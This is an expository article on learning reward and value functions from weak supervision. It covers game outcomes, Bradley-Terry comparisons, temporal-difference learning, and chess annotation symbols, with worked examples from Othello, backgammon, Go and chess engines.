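# Learning reward and value functions from weak or qualitative supervision instead of expert demonstrations

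## What are reward and value functions, and what counts as weak supervision?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and tries to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the program receives after each step. The reward function, the rule that produces these numbers, defines the task. A designer usually writes it by hand, which is harder than it sounds. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded once all the dirt is gone. The robot sees the dirt only through a camera, so it gets the same reward for covering the dirt as for removing it.

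The alternative is to learn the function from people. In inverse reinforcement learning, an expert performs the task and a program infers a reward function that would make that performance sensible. But experts are scarce, and people can often judge tasks they cannot perform, as when a listener hears a wrong note in a sonata he could not play. So researchers have also looked for ways to learn from weaker evidence, such as the result of a game, a tick or cross for an attempt, a grade, or a preference for one attempt over another. This is called weak supervision, or qualitative supervision when it uses words and symbols instead of numbers. Some of these methods learn a reward function and others a value function, and the two are easy to confuse.

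### Reward and value in one small room

A robot stands at the door of a room, with its charging dock on the far side. It can cross the rug in the middle in two moves or go around by the wall in three. This example simplifies a grid world in Jeon, Milli and Dragan's *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020).

A *state* is a description of the situation that includes everything relevant to what happens next; here it is just the square the robot stands on. An *action* is a move available in that state. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. Let the reward function give +10 for arriving at the dock, −4 for stepping onto the rug and 0 for any other move. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an attempt, with later rewards usually discounted, meaning that each step of delay multiplies them by a factor a little below one. With a factor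 of 0.9, the two routes come out as follows:

$$\text{rug: } -4 + 0.9 \times 10 = 5 \qquad\qquad \text{wall: } 0 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$$

The *value function* gives the expected return from each state when the robot follows a given policy from there. The same state can have different values under different policies. The door's value is 8.1 if the robot goes round, 5 if it crosses, and 6.55 if it tosses a fair coin at the door to decide.

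A square can have a high value even if stepping onto it brings a low reward. Stepping onto the rug brings the worst reward in the task, but the rug square has a value of 10 because the dock is then one move away. The first corner on the wall route has a value of only 9, so a robot that simply moved to the neighbouring square with the highest value would take the rug route, which is worse. To choose correctly, the robot has to add the reward for the move to the discounted value of the square it leads to. The reward function defines what counts as doing well, and the values follow from it. If the designer cuts the rug penalty from 4 to 0.5, the rug route returns 8.5 and becomes the better one.

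### Chess, where the rules fix the reward

In chess, the rules supply the reward, so only the values of positions are unknown. A win earns +1, a draw 0, and a loss −1, and no move before the end earns anything. A player who knew the value of every position could therefore choose moves by value alone, without having to account for rewards along the way.

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) distinguishes a position's exact value from an approximate one. The exact value is the result under perfect play, which is a win, draw or loss. In Nim, a game in which players remove matches from piles, simple binary arithmetic gives the exact value, and engineers had already built a machine that played perfectly. Chess positions also have exact values in principle, but calculating one for the opening position means following about 10<sup>120</sup> lines of play. Shannon estimated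 that choosing the first move this way would take more than 10<sup>90</sup> years.

Chess programs therefore rely on an *evaluation function*, an estimate of how good a position is. The program looks some moves ahead, applies the estimate to the positions where it stops, and picks the move that leads to the best result, assuming the opponent also replies well. Shannon's estimate had a continuous range, which he thought was right because a player who is a queen ahead has an easy win, while a player who is a pawn ahead may have a very difficult one. This difference wouldn't matter to perfect players, so the value of a position, as in the robot's room, depends on the policies of the people who play on from it.

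Shannon's formula counted material at roughly 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with smaller terms for pawn structure and mobility. He also listed the maxim that an exposed king is a weakness until the endgame. Two features are enough to follow most of the arguments about learning:

$$E = w_m\, m + w_k\, k$$

Here $m$ is White's material minus Black's, in Shannon's points. The king-safety feature $k$ is −1 if only White's king is exposed, +1 if only Black's is, and 0 otherwise. Suppose $w_m = 0.5$ and $w_k = 1$, so that an exposed king is as bad as being two pawns down. These weights are invented, but they let us ask which kinds of evidence could lead a program to them, and how close it could get.

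### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | In the robot's room | In chess | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Demonstration*: a record of someone performing the task, offered as behaviour to learn from | Someone steers the robot round by the wall | The moves of a master's game | Perform the task |
| *Outcome label*: a single verdict on a whole attempt | "Reached the dock" | "White won" | See how it ended |
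| *Graded annotation*: a verdict from an ordered set of symbols or words, with no numbers attached | "Poor", for the rug route | "?" after a mistake | Judge against a standard |
| *Comparison*: a statement that one position, action or attempt is better than another | The wall route is better than the rug route | White stands better here than there | Judge one thing against another |

The same record can belong in two rows of the table. A master's game is a demonstration for a program that learns from the moves, but an outcome label for a program that uses only the result. The easiest labels to collect can miss what matters most. For example, "reached the dock" is true of both routes, so no number of these labels would show that the owner cares about the rug.

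Comparisons differ in how much they demand of the judge. Someone who compares two actions in one state needs to know where each leads in the long run, which is close to knowing how to perform the task. Wirth and colleagues regard comparisons of states as slightly less demanding, and comparisons of whole attempts as the least demanding, because the judge can see the outcome. But the algorithm then has to work out which steps of the attempt account for the judge's preference, a problem called *credit assignment*. Comparisons of single actions or states can be ambiguous, because the judge may have meant "better right now" or "better in the end", and there is no obvious way to combine the two.

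Grades are easy to convert into pairwise preferences, because anything marked "good" is preferred to anything marked "poor". Wirth and colleagues point out that pairwise preferences can't be converted back into grades, because they don't determine which grade each item should get. A ranking contains more information than a single preference, but they doubt whether people can convey the extra information reliably.

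Language models are now the most familiar example. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training such models with human judgements, contrasts two stages of training. In instruction fine-tuning, the model learns from demonstrations by reproducing good answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In preference training, it learns from judgements about which entire response is better, rather than from a response to copy.

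### Fitting moves and fitting values

Game programmers were already using both demonstrations and labels in the 1980s. Buro (1995) named the two strategies in *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions*. In *move adaptation*, the programmer tunes the evaluation function's weights so that the program's searches yield the experts' moves as often as possible. In *value adaptation*, the programmer takes positions labeled with, for example, the final result of the game and fits the evaluation function to a model of those labels.

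Take a position in which White can win a pawn at the cost of exposing the king. Grabbing the pawn gives $m = 1$ and $k = -1$, so $E = -0.5$. Declining leaves both features, and $E$, at 0. An expert declines, and a program with weights of 0.5 and 1 makes the same choice. So does a program with weights of 5 and 10, or of 0.05 and 0.1, or one that adds 3 to every evaluation. This was Buro's objection to fitting moves: any positive multiple of a linear evaluation, plus any constant, produces the same decisions. (One move on its own establishes even less, namely that $w_k$ is larger than $w_m$. More moves would narrow the ratio.)

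This freedom is harmless when choosing a move, but it causes problems when a program has separate weights for different phases of the game. Each set of weights then has its own arbitrary scale and offset, so the values of an opening position and a late one can't be compared directly. Strong programs need such comparisons, for example to choose among lines in an opening book, and Buro considered comparability central to the strength of his Othello program, Logistello.

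Value adaptation can remove the freedom, provided the labels mean the same thing throughout the game. If the label is the result, the usual link between evaluation and label is the *logistic curve*:

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-E}}$$

An evaluation of 0 means an even chance of winning. For a player who is a pawn ahead with both kings safe, $E = 0.5$ and the chance is 62%. Multiplying all the weights by a constant now changes the predicted chance. With weights of 5 and 10 the same extra pawn would mean a 99% chance, and with 0.05 and 0.1 it would mean 51%. A modest collection of finished games would show which weights are closest. If a draw counts as half a win, as it did for Buro, $P$ is the expected score. With rewards of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and no discounting, the value as defined for the robot is $2P - 1$, or about 0.24 for the extra pawn. $E$ is not strictly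 that value, but it ranks positions in the same order and is easier to build from a sum of features.

The invented weight for a pawn is in a reasonable range. The chess website Lichess converts computer evaluations into winning chances with a logistic curve whose slope is 0.00368 per hundredth of a pawn. That is 0.37 per pawn, which gives a player one pawn ahead a 59% chance. The benchmark is games among 2300-rated players. Fischer and Kannan (2007) used the same shape of curve to model 405,460 computer games from material alone in *Pawn Advantage, Win Percentage, and Elo*.

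Chess software has since moved towards evaluations with this kind of meaning. An evaluation of +1.0 from Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player, used to mean a one-pawn advantage. As the evaluation became less tied to material, the developers redefined the scale so that +1.0 now means a 50% probability of winning. They derived the curve from games that Stockfish played against itself, and they warn that the probability depends on the opponent and the time limit. Even an evaluation with a clear meaning is therefore a value under a particular policy, in this case Stockfish's, and +1.0 does not give an amateur's chance of winning.

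### Comparisons and noisy choices

Comparisons need a formula of their own, and the common choice is the *Bradley-Terry model*. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) traces it to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. Each option $i$ has a positive strength $\pi_i = e^{x_i}$, and

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x_i - x_j)}}$$

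This applies the same logistic curve to a difference. Suppose White is a pawn ahead in two positions, with both kings safe in the first ($E = 0.5$) and White's king exposed in the second ($E = -0.5$). If we use the evaluations as the $x$ values, the difference is 1, and a judge prefers the first position 73% of the time. This assumes that judges' uncertainty when comparing positions has the same scale as the uncertainty in game outcomes, and there is no particular reason why it should.

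Elo ratings are Bradley-Terry strengths for chess players, scaled so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Only the differences between ratings matter, as *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) notes about the same scale when it is used for language models. The University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) calculates that a 200-point lead gives an expected score of about 76%.

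People also choose among more than two options, and a person who steers a robot is choosing among every path the robot could take. For this, Jeon and colleagues use a model of *noisily rational choice*, in which the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its return $R$:

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta R(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta R(c')}}$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. Suppose the robot's owner can choose the wall route with a return of 8.1, the rug route with 5, or leaving the robot at the door with 0. At $\beta = 0.5$, the owner chooses the wall 81% of the time, the rug 17% and the door 1%. At $\beta = 1$, the owner chooses the wall 96% of the time, and at $\beta = 0$ all three choices are equally likely. If only the two routes are available, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry, and the owner chooses the wall 82% of the time at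 $\beta = 0.5$. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by deriving it for a person whose choices are, on average, within some margin of the best and otherwise as unpredictable as possible. A wider margin means a smaller $\beta$.

In this model, demonstrations and comparisons differ mainly in the set of options the person chooses from. In the grid world of Jeon and colleagues, a comparison between two paths that both end at the goal rules out reward functions that favour walking on the rug, but leaves open whether the goal is worth reaching. A demonstration of the better path also rules out reward functions that make the goal bad, since the demonstrator could have gone elsewhere. A demonstration can rule out more because the person chose it over more alternatives, but those alternatives aren't listed, so the program has to guess them. If a visitor walks around the rug because he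 thought it was wet, his path doesn't show whether he would avoid a dry one.

In the formula, $\beta$ and the return appear only as a product, so doubling every return and halving $\beta$ changes no probability. Adding the same amount to every option's return also leaves the probabilities unchanged. Part of Buro's freedom therefore remains in data about choices. The data don't determine the offset, and they determine the scale only relative to the chooser's inconsistency. Game results don't have this problem, because half a point has the same value whoever records it.

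## How can an evaluation function be learned from who won?

A program can play thousands of games against itself, and the rules determine unambiguously who won each one, so the programmer needs no judge. But a result applies to a whole game, while an evaluation function has to score single positions. Programmers usually take the crude approach of giving every position the result of its game, and rely on a large number of games to average out the mistakes.

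### From finished games to weights

The programmer collects finished games and labels each position 1 if White went on to win, 0 if White lost and ½ for a draw. Next comes the fit, which looks for the weights that make the recorded results most probable under the logistic curve. If $P_i$ is the predicted chance for position $i$ and $y_i$ is its label, the fit maximises

$$\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log P_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-P_i) \,\right]$$

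The program then uses the fitted evaluation in its search. Buro points out in *From Simple Features to Sophisticated Evaluation Functions* that the search can skip the logistic curve, because $E$ alone ranks positions in the same order.

A simple way to do the fit is to take the positions one at a time and adjust every weight a little after each:

$$w_j \leftarrow w_j + \alpha\,(y - P)\,x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the feature that the weight multiplies, and $\alpha$ is a small step size, say 0.01. Suppose White is two pawns up with both kings safe, but goes on to lose. With a weight of 0.5 per pawn, $E = 1$ and White's predicted chance of winning is 73%. The error $y - P$ is −0.73 and $m$ is 2, so the weight falls by about 0.015, to 0.485, and the next prediction for such a position is 72.5%. A win would have raised the weight by only 0.005, because the predicted chance of winning was already high.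 If players who are two pawns up really do win 73% of the time, the many small rises and the few larger falls cancel out, and the weight stays near 0.5.

The king-safety weight doesn't change in this example because $k$ is 0. If White's king had been exposed, $E$ would have been 0 and the prediction 50%. The update after White's defeat would then have lowered the pawn weight by 0.01 and raised the king weight by 0.005. One result can't show whether White lost because of the exposed king or, say, because White blundered a queen thirty moves later, so the fit depends on other games in which the same features occur in different combinations.

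With this model, the sum above has a single peak except in rare cases, so the starting weights don't affect the result. Buro used the Newton-Raphson method, which takes the curvature of the sum into account and usually needs only a few steps. The estimates may fail to converge if every label is a certain win or loss. To prevent this, he entered a won position as 99 wins in 100 tries and a lost one as 1 win in 100.

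Chess programmers call a closely related procedure Texel tuning, after the engine Texel. Peter Österlund, who wrote the engine, described the procedure in 2014. He minimised the squared difference between the predicted and actual results. He also had the program play out pending captures before evaluating a position, because counting material in the middle of an exchange is misleading.

### Sixty thousand Othello games

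Preparing the games and labels can take a lot of work before any fitting starts, as it did in Buro's 1995 experiment with Othello. In this game, two players place discs on an 8×8 board and turn over opposing discs trapped between their own. The player with more discs at the end wins. Nobody can turn over a disc in a corner, so corners are very valuable.

Over two years, early versions of Logistello and REV, a program by Igor Đurđanović, played about 60,000 games. The games started from every seven-move opening, most of which left one side better off. The programs had only five to ten minutes of thinking time, and they mostly played well but sometimes blundered badly enough to lose a corner.

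Buro needed those blunders because good players know which features matter and compete for them, so neither side gets far ahead on any of them. If both players always keep their kings safe, $k$ is 0 in every position and every update to its weight is 0 too, so a program could train on a million such games without learning that an exposed king loses. Material causes a related problem because, as Buro notes, players in high-quality games hardly ever lose it without compensation. A master who is a pawn down has often given it up for some other advantage, and if none of the features measure that advantage, the fit will undervalue pawns.

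Games between strong players contain the finer points of play, so Buro advised choosing games with at least one good player, including some in which a serious mistake is made and punished. This probably biases the fit, because the better player tends both to be ahead and to win, and the fit then attributes part of the effect of that player's skill to the features. Still, an evaluation function has to handle bad positions, because a brute-force search examines many ridiculous positions that no sensible player would reach, and the program must score them as bad to avoid them.

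The labels also needed correction, because a late blunder reverses the result of a game and gives the positions before it the wrong label. This makes labels least reliable in the opening. Buro had programs solve positions 20 moves before the end, and he occasionally used newer versions to find and correct obvious errors in the older games. He then joined all the games into one tree and passed the results back from the ends, assuming that each player would choose the best of the recorded continuations. If White lost one game from a position but another game showed a win from it, the position now counted as won.

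About 5% of the positions were draws. Buro kept them because a draw gives exact information about which features balance each other. He grouped positions into stages by the number of discs on the board, with some overlap between neighbouring stages, and fitted separate weights for each stage. Logistello had 13 features at this point. Some described patterns of discs along lines of the board, and two measured mobility.

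He compared three statistical models that all turn features into a winning chance through the same S-shaped curve. The *quadratic discriminant* treats the features of won positions as one bell-shaped cloud and those of lost positions as another, and uses Bayes' rule to infer which cloud a new position probably comes from. Because the clouds can have different shapes, $E$ contains squares and products of features. *Fisher's linear discriminant* assumes that both clouds have the same shape, which reduces $E$ to a weighted sum. *Logistic regression*, the procedure described above, also uses a weighted sum but doesn't assume bell-shaped clouds, so it can handle features that take only a few values, such as castling status.

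Three versions of Logistello, one per model, then played each other. Each match used 100 nearly even starting positions, and the programs played each position twice, swapping colours for the second game. The results below are for the first program named.

| Match | Minutes per player | Won–drawn–lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic v. quadratic | 30 v. 30 | 116–15–69 | 61.8% |
| Fisher v. quadratic | 30 v. 30 | 112–15–73 | 59.8% |
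| Logistic v. Fisher | 30 v. 30 | 93–35–72 | 55.3% |
| Logistic v. Fisher | 30 v. 36 | 86–24–90 | 49.0% |
| Logistic v. quadratic | 30 v. 38 | 93–33–74 | 54.8% |
| Fisher v. quadratic | 30 v. 38 | 84–30–86 | 49.5% |
| Logistic v. quadratic | 30 v. 45 | 88–26–86 | 50.5% |

By Buro's conservative test, only scores above 59% were significant at the 5% level. Both linear models therefore beat the quadratic one significantly when given equal time, but logistic regression's advantage over Fisher's method was not significant. Buro still took that advantage as a sign that the features were not even approximately bell-shaped. He may have been right, but if we treat the games as independent, two equally strong programs would produce a gap as wide as 93 to 72 about one time in ten.

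The quadratic version searched about 20% more slowly. With 25% more time to compensate, it matched Fisher's method but still did worse than logistic regression, though not significantly. Buro found that the won and lost positions formed clusters of almost the same shape, so the extra terms added little. The experiment is stronger evidence for simple, fast evaluations than for logistic regression in particular.

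Logistello played well when it learned from who won. *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning* (Buro, 2000) describes a later version with about 1.2 million weights, fitted by linear regression to several million positions from self-play. The change improved play about as much as searching two moves deeper or using a computer ten times as fast. In August 1997, on an ordinary PC, this version beat the human world champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0. Its training labels were no longer simply who had won, but exact values where the program could calculate them and approximations elsewhere.

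### Learning from the next estimate

Buro suggested one way to get such approximations. The programmer first tunes the endgame weights, then uses searches with those weights to label slightly earlier positions, and continues back towards the opening. *Temporal-difference learning* applies a similar idea at every move. It trains each estimate towards the next one:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(P_{t+1} - P_t)\,\nabla P_t$$

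The last factor, the gradient, measures how much each weight affects the estimate $P_t$. At the end of the game, the actual result $z$ replaces $P_{t+1}$.

Suppose a program estimates White's chance of winning at 73% when White is two pawns up, and at 62% a move later, when White is only one pawn up. The program can lower the first estimate towards 62% without waiting for the game to end. If White blunders much later and loses, the loss mainly affects estimates for positions close to the blunder. Training on the final result would instead pull the 73% estimate towards 0.

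The final result of a game is a noisy training target, but on average it matches the players' real winning chances. The function's estimate for the next position is less noisy, but it is wrong for as long as the weights are wrong. At the start of training, only the ends of games contain real information, and that information takes many games to spread back to earlier positions.

A parameter called $\lambda$ lets the programmer choose a compromise by setting how far back each correction reaches. At $\lambda = 0$, a surprise changes only the estimate just before it. At $\lambda = 1$, it changes all the earlier estimates in the game equally. If the weights stay fixed during the game, the corrections to $P_t$ then add up to

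$$(P_{t+1}-P_t) + (P_{t+2}-P_{t+1}) + \dots + (z-P_n) = z - P_t$$

where $P_n$ is the last estimate before the result. This is exactly the error that a final-result label would give.

Gerald Tesauro used this method at IBM in the 1990s to build TD-Gammon, a backgammon program. Its neural network estimated each side's chances of an ordinary win and of a gammon, which counts double. The network learned by playing against itself. Small values of $\lambda$ worked about equally well and large values worked worse, so after 1992 Tesauro set $\lambda$ to 0, which also halved the computation. Final results may be especially poor labels in backgammon, because a player can lose from a good position through unlucky dice rolls.

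An early version of TD-Gammon took only the raw board position as input, without hand-made features. It played about as well as Tesauro's earlier program Neurogammon, which had learned from an expert's evaluations of individual positions. Learning from the results of self-play games had therefore worked about as well as learning from an expert's judgement, although both programs played only at the level of an intermediate human. With Neurogammon's hand-made features added, TD-Gammon played better than all earlier backgammon programs. After 1.5 million games of self-play, the 1993 version finished one point behind the expert Bill Robertie over 40 games.

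TD-Gammon also played some openings differently from the experts. After certain opening rolls, experts usually exposed a checker to attack in the hope of gaining a strong point, but TD-Gammon chose a safer move. Tournament players tried the safer move, and within a few years it had replaced the old one, though the old move later returned for one of the rolls. A program trained to copy expert moves would have learned the old move.

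Buro noted in 1995 that attempts to repeat Tesauro's success had not yet produced strong tournament programs for games without dice. Tesauro suspected that the dice were responsible for his success. Dice certainly force variety on the players, whereas Buro had to create it with unbalanced openings.

### Many positions, one result

A large neural network can memorise the results of 60,000 games, which an evaluation with 13 weights can't do. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver et al., 2016) reports this problem in training AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's *value network* predicts the winner from a position. Successive positions in a game of Go differ by just one stone, but they are all labelled with the same winner. The network can therefore learn to recognise the game and recall who won, without learning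 much about what makes a position good.

AlphaGo's first value network learned from complete games between people on an online server. It overfit, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. A second network trained on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, and its errors were 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones. The small gap between these errors is evidence that the new data reduced overfitting. The fall from 0.37 to 0.234 is harder to interpret, because the second set of games had different players and may have been easier to predict.

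Training on only one position per game wastes data, and may be unnecessary with enough games. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained a network for Leela Chess Zero, a leading open-source chess program, on 500 million self-play games of roughly 200 positions each. Training ran for 3.7 million steps with 4,096 positions per step, or about 30 positions per game. None of their training runs overfitted, which they thought was probably because the datasets were so large relative to the networks.

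### Results mixed with search scores

Leela follows the design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Leela's network has two outputs. The *policy head* suggests moves and learns from how often the search explored each move during self-play. The *value head* predicts whether the game will end in a win, draw or loss. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement for Leela's current network design. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) confirms that the value head of one released network learned from game outcomes, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) gives the same account of a smaller Leela network.

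Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* explains that the search still needs a single number, and the simplest is the chance of a win minus the chance of a loss. This is again $2P - 1$, the value of a position in chess.

An evaluation function can also learn from search scores. *Understanding Training against Q as Knowledge Distillation* (Cyanogenoid, 2018), by a Leela developer, discusses training Leela's value head on $q$, the average evaluation a search finds when it explores a position. It relates this to *knowledge distillation*, in which one network learns from the outputs of another. A search score is specific to its position, whereas the game's final result also reflects everything that happened afterwards. But any mistakes in the network that guided the search carry over into the score.

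Monroe and Chalmers give an example of a position that a search can misjudge. In a computer tournament, Leela held a draw against Stockfish by building a *fortress*, a position that the stronger side can't break into. Stockfish evaluated one such position at +7 after searching 11 billion positions, and its evaluation stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. At the time, +3 meant roughly a 99% chance of winning. Monroe and Chalmers's largest network, without any search, gave a 76% chance of a draw. Games that reach fortresses end in draws regardless of the search scores, so a network can learn about fortresses from results. But this was a single, hand-picked position, and according to Stockfish 18's release notes, its improved search handles fortresses significantly better.

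Stockfish uses a much smaller network because its search is so fast, over 500 million positions a second on the most powerful hardware. Its training code can blend search scores with results:

$$\text{target} = \lambda\,\sigma(s) + (1-\lambda)\,z$$

Here $s$ is a search score, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that converts it into an expected result, and $z$ is the actual result. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to Tesauro's.) Suppose the search also gives White, two pawns up, a 73% chance, but White lost. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the target is 51%. White's loss still pulls the estimate down, but only three tenths as strongly as it would if the result were the only target.

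A TalkChess forum post, *TL;DR*, says similar blends are common among chess programmers. It calls it surprising that the programmers minimise squared error, when a statistician would expect a measure designed for probabilities, such as the one Buro maximised.

The weight on results can change during training. In a Stockfish recipe recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240217-1611* (2024), $\lambda$ started at 1.0, so that only search scores counted, and was set to fall to 0.7 after 1,000 rounds. The developers adopted the network from round 819, when results made up about a quarter of the target.

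By 2026 most of the labels came from Leela. Stockfish 18's developers had set up training to use more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. For version 19, they used hundreds of billions of positions and rescored all of them with a strong Leela network. Game results still affect Stockfish's training, but much of their influence is now indirect, because Stockfish's network learns from the estimates of Leela's network, which learns from who won Leela's own games.

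### Whose winning chances?

Buro defined his target as the result under perfect play, and his corrections moved the labels in that direction. Uncorrected results measure the chance of winning when the players who produced the data finish the game. Suppose White won 73% of the recorded games in which it reached a two-pawn lead. Perhaps White could force a win in 73% of those positions and always did, or perhaps it could force a win in all of them and failed to in 27%. The labels would look the same in both cases, but better features would help only in the first, and data from stronger players only in the second.

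The difference can be large in a single position. Suppose a position is a draw with perfect play, but Black has to find one difficult move to hold the draw and misses it in six games out of ten. White's expected score is 0.6 plus half of 0.4, or 0.8, which corresponds to a value of +0.6, while the exact value is 0. The higher number is more useful against opponents like the ones in the data, but misleading against an opponent who always finds the move.

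A change in the rules of play has a similar effect. TD-Gammon learned without the doubling cube, which lets backgammon players raise the stakes during a game, and Tesauro used separate formulas to turn its estimates into doubling decisions. In 1998 the world champion, Malcolm Davis, beat it by only 8 points in a 100-game exhibition, in which it lost 32 points through a single doubling mistake.

Stockfish's developers have to keep refitting the curve that converts its internal scores into winning chances. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) records a refit based on two million games between recent versions. The internal score that counts as +1.0 fell from 385 to 304, so a position that had shown as about +0.79 now showed as +1.0. Either the newer versions were winning with smaller advantages, or their networks assigned lower scores to the same advantage.

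## What can be learned from the symbols that chess annotators write?

A result covers a whole game, but chess annotators judge individual positions and moves. Their judgements are usually good, because they aren't playing against a clock and can consult colleagues, books and computers. Databases hold tens of thousands of annotated games. But many of the judgements are written as symbols, and nobody has defined how much better a "good" move is than an "interesting" one, or how often a player with a "moderate advantage" goes on to win.

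### Two scales that don't mix

Annotators use one set of symbols for moves and another for positions. The *Chess Informant* book series popularised both.

| What the annotator grades | Symbols, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| A move, for the player who made it | !! very good, ! good, !? interesting, ?! speculative, ? poor, ?? very poor |
| A position, from White's side | +− White has a decisive advantage, ± a moderate one, ⩲ a slight one, = equal, ⩱ Black has a slight advantage, ∓ a moderate one, −+ a decisive one |

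There is also a symbol for "unclear", which has no place in the order.

Symbols for moves and symbols for positions need separate scales, even though good moves tend to lead to good positions. Wirth and Fürnkranz explain why in *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations*, a 2012 study from the Technical University of Darmstadt. In reinforcement-learning terms, a position symbol grades the value of a state, while a move symbol grades an action against the other actions available there. A "!!" may mark the only move that saves a lost game, and the player who finds it may have nothing better than equality afterwards. A "?" may mark a move that misses a checkmate but still leaves the player winning easily. A program that put both kinds of symbol on one scale would learn to rate the equal position above the winning one.

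The "!!" also depends on how hard the move is to find. Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, collected 820 moves that Lichess users had marked "!!" and trained classifiers to tell them from other annotated moves. Guessing would be right half the time. A classifier that used only a strong engine's winning chances before and after the move reached 61%. The best reached 79% by also using the shape of the search tree and estimates from Maia, an engine that imitates human players. If the strong engine's estimate stayed the same and Maia's fell, the predicted brilliance rose slightly. Amateurs wrote these annotations, and grandmasters may use the symbol differently.

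### From symbols to weights

Wirth and Fürnkranz used only the ranking of the symbols, so they didn't have to assign them numerical values. They took their data from ChessBase's Mega Database 2012, which has more than 5 million games, and found annotations, many by grandmasters, in 86,767 of those games.

Their program replayed each annotated game and noted every position with a position symbol. If two positions in the same game had different symbols, it recorded a preference for the one that the annotator considered better for White. It never compared positions from different games, because there would have been too many pairs to process and because one annotator may call an advantage decisive that another would call moderate.

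The program compared moves only with alternatives in the same position. These alternatives come from the variations that annotators add, which are short lines of play that a player could have chosen instead. In one game from the 2012 study, Black is in trouble after a mistake and has three moves to consider. The annotator marks a pawn move "?!" and a knight capture "??", and a queen capture ranks between them, so the position yields three preferences. The best of the three moves is marked as dubious, which is another reason not to read "?!" as a grade for the position.

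A preference between two moves then becomes a preference between the positions they lead to. Annotators often continue a variation for several moves and judge the position at its end, so the program followed the annotator's line and used that final position. Wirth and Fürnkranz (2014), in *Preference Learning from Annotated Game Databases*, compared this with using the position right after the move and with having the engine play out captures first. Following the line without playing out captures worked best every time.

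The weights were for Cuckoo, an open-source engine that Peter Österlund wrote before Texel. Cuckoo's evaluation is a weighted sum of 16 features, so each preference becomes a condition on the weights. With $\varphi(p)$ for the list of a position's features,

$$E(p_1) > E(p_2) \iff w \cdot \big(\varphi(p_1) - \varphi(p_2)\big) > 0$$

In an example using the earlier two-feature evaluation, with material $m$ and king safety $k$, White is a pawn down early in the game but Black's king is exposed. The features are (−1, 1), and the annotator writes ⩲. Later, material is level and White's king is exposed, so the features are (0, −1), and the annotator writes ∓. The first symbol is more favorable to White, so the first position must score higher than the second. Subtracting the second position's features from the first's gives (−1, 2), so the weights must satisfy $-w_m + 2w_k > 0$. The invented weights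 $w_m = 0.5$ and $w_k = 1$ do, giving 1.5.

To find weights that satisfy as many such conditions as possible, Wirth and Fürnkranz used a *ranking support vector machine*, which Thorsten Joachims had devised to improve search engines from users' clicks. If $d_i$ is the feature difference for pair $i$, the method solves

$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad w\cdot d_i \ge 1 - \xi_i,\ \ \xi_i \ge 0$$

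Training looks for small weights that score the preferred position at least 1 higher than the other. Any shortfall $\xi_i$ adds a penalty, weighted by $C$. Because the margin of 1 is arbitrary, the fitted evaluation ranks positions but doesn't estimate either side's chance of winning. The last step was to copy the weights into Cuckoo and run it in games.

### How well the learned weights played

The 2012 study used only move symbols, which yielded about 190,000 usable preferences. Wirth and Fürnkranz first tested how often various models could predict which of two moves the annotator preferred, using pairs the models had not trained on.

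| Model | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Neural network (multilayer perceptron) | 68.7% |
| Random forest | 68.6% |
| Naive Bayes tree | 68.0% |
| J48 decision tree | 67.2% |
| Pegasos, a linear support vector machine | 66.5% |
| Cuckoo's original weights | 66.2% |
| LIBLINEAR, a linear classifier | 65.2% |
| Ranking support vector machine | 65.1% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so none of these scores is impressive. Contradictory annotations can't be the main reason they are low, because fewer than 0.2% of the preferences directly contradicted each other. The 16 features probably miss much of what annotators see.

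The ranking support vector machine came last, and it supplied the weights for the engine. It could have produced Cuckoo's original weights, which put the annotators' own pairs in the right order slightly more often than the weights it learned. The fitting method therefore left some of the information in the data unused. This may be because it minimises the total shortfall in the margins instead of the number of misordered pairs, so a few badly misjudged pairs can change the weights a lot.

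Six versions of the engine, trained on between 5% and 100% of the preferences, then played each other, the original Cuckoo and a version that picked new random weights for every evaluation. The random version had a rating of 2332 and the original 2966. The learned versions were all rated between 2520 and 2640 and, apart from an outlier at 5%, improved with more data. Training on the annotations was clearly better than using random weights, but the best learned version was still 326 points below the original, which gives the original an expected score of about 87% against it.

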